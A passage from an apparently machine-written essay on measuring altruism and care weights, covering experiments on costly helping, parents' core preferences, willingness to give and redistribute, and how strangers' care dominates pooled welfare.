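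Agranov and colleagues also changed how experimenters measure concern for others. Usually, a participant chooses between two options for somebody else and loses nothing either way. A selfish participant has no reason to choose carefully, but her answers still look like preferences. In their method, helping costs the participant money. For example, Ana might choose between keeping £10 minus x and giving Femi a payment that increases with x. If he gets 2x for certain, she might be indifferent when x is 4. If he gets an even chance of 4x, she might be indifferent only when x is 5. She needs a larger x before she will give him the gamble, so she prefers the sure amount for him. A selfish person keeps the money in both cases until almost nothing is left.

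This method identified a substantial group of selfish participants, similar in share to the roughly 25 per cent that Fisman and colleagues found in 2007. But people who weren't selfish also chose differently when helping meant giving something up, and those choices predicted held-out answers better than choices that involved no sacrifice. A reward model learns from comparisons that involve no sacrifice, since a rater who judges a reply for another user gives up nothing whichever reply she picks.

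Even choices that require a sacrifice can mislead a learner. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Exley in which people became less willing to give to a charity when the charity's payment was uncertain, apparently because the risk gave them an excuse not to give. A learner that observed Ana only in such situations would underestimate how much she cares.

A further difficulty is that parents may spend their own money on their children. The experiment on linking preferences used sums of money, according to the replication notes in Ecosyste.ms' *mmzame*. If Ana would spend a pound she receives on Cleo's shoes, her choices "for herself" already include her concern for Cleo, so subtracting them from her other choices wouldn't isolate that concern.

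Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, propose a different way to find what a parent wants apart from her concern for her child, which is to look at choices where the child is indifferent. Suppose Ana's child Cleo likes the seaside and the mountains equally, and Ana books the mountains. Ana's choice can't be a concession to Cleo, so it shows what they call her core preference. If Cleo later prefers the seaside and Ana books that instead, Ana is departing from her core preference for Cleo's sake.

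They prove that such ties determine the core preference completely if, for any two options that a child might rank either way, some possible child is indifferent between them. If Cleo is only ever indifferent between the mountains and staying at home, the ties can't show whether Ana's own first choice is the seaside. In practice, an observer would have to wait for Cleo's tastes to change, or watch how Ana treats other children, whom she may not love as much. The theory also assumes that Ana knows exactly what Cleo wants.

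Dziewulski and Woźny define one parent as more altruistic than another if the child, whatever its tastes, always likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's. They then show that a parent is altruistic when she never goes against a preference that she and the child share. This standard is modest, since even a parent who ignores her child's wishes entirely meets it as a limiting case. She always follows her own preferences, so she never goes against one that the child shares.

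The core preference is too broad for Mori's purposes. Suppose Cleo doesn't mind whether she learns the piano or the violin, and Ana chooses the piano because she thinks it will be better for Cleo. Since Cleo is indifferent, Ana's choice reveals part of her core preference, although it is a wish about Cleo's life. Dziewulski and Woźny treat "egocentric" and "paternalistic" parents as the same type, so their method separates Ana's response to Cleo's wishes from everything else Ana wants, but it doesn't separate Ana's own welfare from her plans for her daughter. It also gives only a ranking, while a corrected sum requires knowing how much more Ana wants one thing than another.

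An experimenter could better isolate Ana's own welfare by varying whether she learns the result of her help. Suppose she can pay to help Cleo, and in half the cases she will never learn whether the help arrived. If she pays much less in those cases, part of her motive was her own relief or pride, which belongs in her self-regarding utility. If she pays the same, most of her concern is for Cleo. But the test can't remove the satisfaction of having tried to help, which Ana gets as soon as she pays.

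### How much care each person receives

Pooling gives each person weight according to how much people care about them, so the result depends on how much people care about strangers and whether they care about all strangers equally.

Most people care about strangers to some extent. Fehr and Charness (2024) review the experimental literature and conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preferences. In Stanley and colleagues' experiment, most participants valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's, which gives a rough estimate of how much weight people give to strangers.

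Bos, Drupp and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Efficiency Tradeoffs in Other-Regarding Preferences*, a project that includes Piacquadio, offer a more detailed description. They measure how person i's utility U responds to small changes in the incomes of i and of two other people, j and k. Writing U_i, U_j and U_k for these responses, they define

willingness to give = (U_j + U_k) / U_i

willingness to redistribute = |U_j − U_k| / U_i

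The first quantity is how much of her own income person i would give up for a small increase in both other people's incomes. The second is how much she would give up to move a little money from one of them to the other. Dividing the second by the first shows how she trades off equality between the other two against their total income.

If an extra pound raises everybody's welfare by the same amount, i's willingness to give is the sum of i's care weights on the other two people, and i's willingness to redistribute is the difference between those weights. Suppose Ana gives Cleo a weight of 0.5 and Noor 0.01. Her willingness to give is then 0.51 and her willingness to redistribute is 0.49. Half the sum of these two numbers is 0.5 and half their difference is 0.01, so the method could recover both of Ana's weights, provided that the experimenter also recorded which girl she favoured.

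In 2025, Bos and colleagues recruited 357 participants in Hamburg and Magdeburg and gave each of them 90 decisions involving three people and 30 involving two. The experiment didn't use people like Cleo and Noor. The researchers fitted models to the choices that give different weights to efficiency, equality and the worst off. All the models treat the other people as interchangeable apart from their incomes, so none can represent a mother who favours her daughter over someone with the same income.

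Preliminary results for 156 participants suggest that people differ widely in how they make these trade-offs. For 67 of them, two or more models fitted equally well, so even 120 decisions per person often weren't enough to identify which kind of concern a participant had.

None of these experiments is enough to estimate the total care a person receives. They measure how much one participant cares about an anonymous other person, which is one kind of entry in the grid of care weights. Noor's total is the sum of a whole column, so estimating it requires knowing how much her neighbours, her teachers and billions of strangers care about her in particular.

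We can see which missing numbers matter by extending the earlier calculation for a world of eight billion people to Cleo and Noor. Suppose Cleo has two parents who each give her a weight of 1, and Noor has none. Each girl gives herself a weight of 1, and every stranger gives both girls the same small weight.

| Weight from each stranger | Total from strangers | Cleo's total divided by Noor's |
|---|---|---|
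| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 1.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1.0000025 |
| 1 in 9 | about 890 million | almost exactly 1 |

The last row uses the weight from Stanley and colleagues' experiment. That weight would make parental love irrelevant to the pooled goal, but a weight measured between two players in a game may not apply to every stranger on Earth. Someone who gave every stranger that weight would give up a unit of her own welfare whenever that brought one unit each to ten strangers, and few people give to charity on that scale. Parents' extra care matters only if the true average weight is close to one in a billion or below, which is far too small for a laboratory game to detect. Votes on policies that affect millions of people would be more informative, because even tiny weights add up across that many people.

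Once strangers supply most of the care, small differences in how much they care about each person matter more than the care parents add. At a weight of 1 in 10,000, strangers who valued orphans 1 per cent less than other children would reduce Noor's total by 8,000, whereas Cleo's parents add only 2 to Cleo's. A difference in Noor's favour would matter just as much. If strangers care about people in the proportions that Layard and Oparina found, and Noor is at 2 on the life satisfaction scale while Cleo is at 8, a point for Noor would count about twice as much in the pooled goal as a point for Cleo.

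Researchers can measure such differences without knowing the absolute size of anyone's care weights. In one of Bos and colleagues' tasks, the participant receives a fixed payment and divides money between two other people, so only her relative concern for those two affects the choice. Giving this task to a representative sample, with recipients who differed in one respect such as having living parents, would show whether strangers favour Cleo or Noor. However, participants would have nothing at stake, and Agranov and colleagues found that choices for other people were least consistent in that condition.
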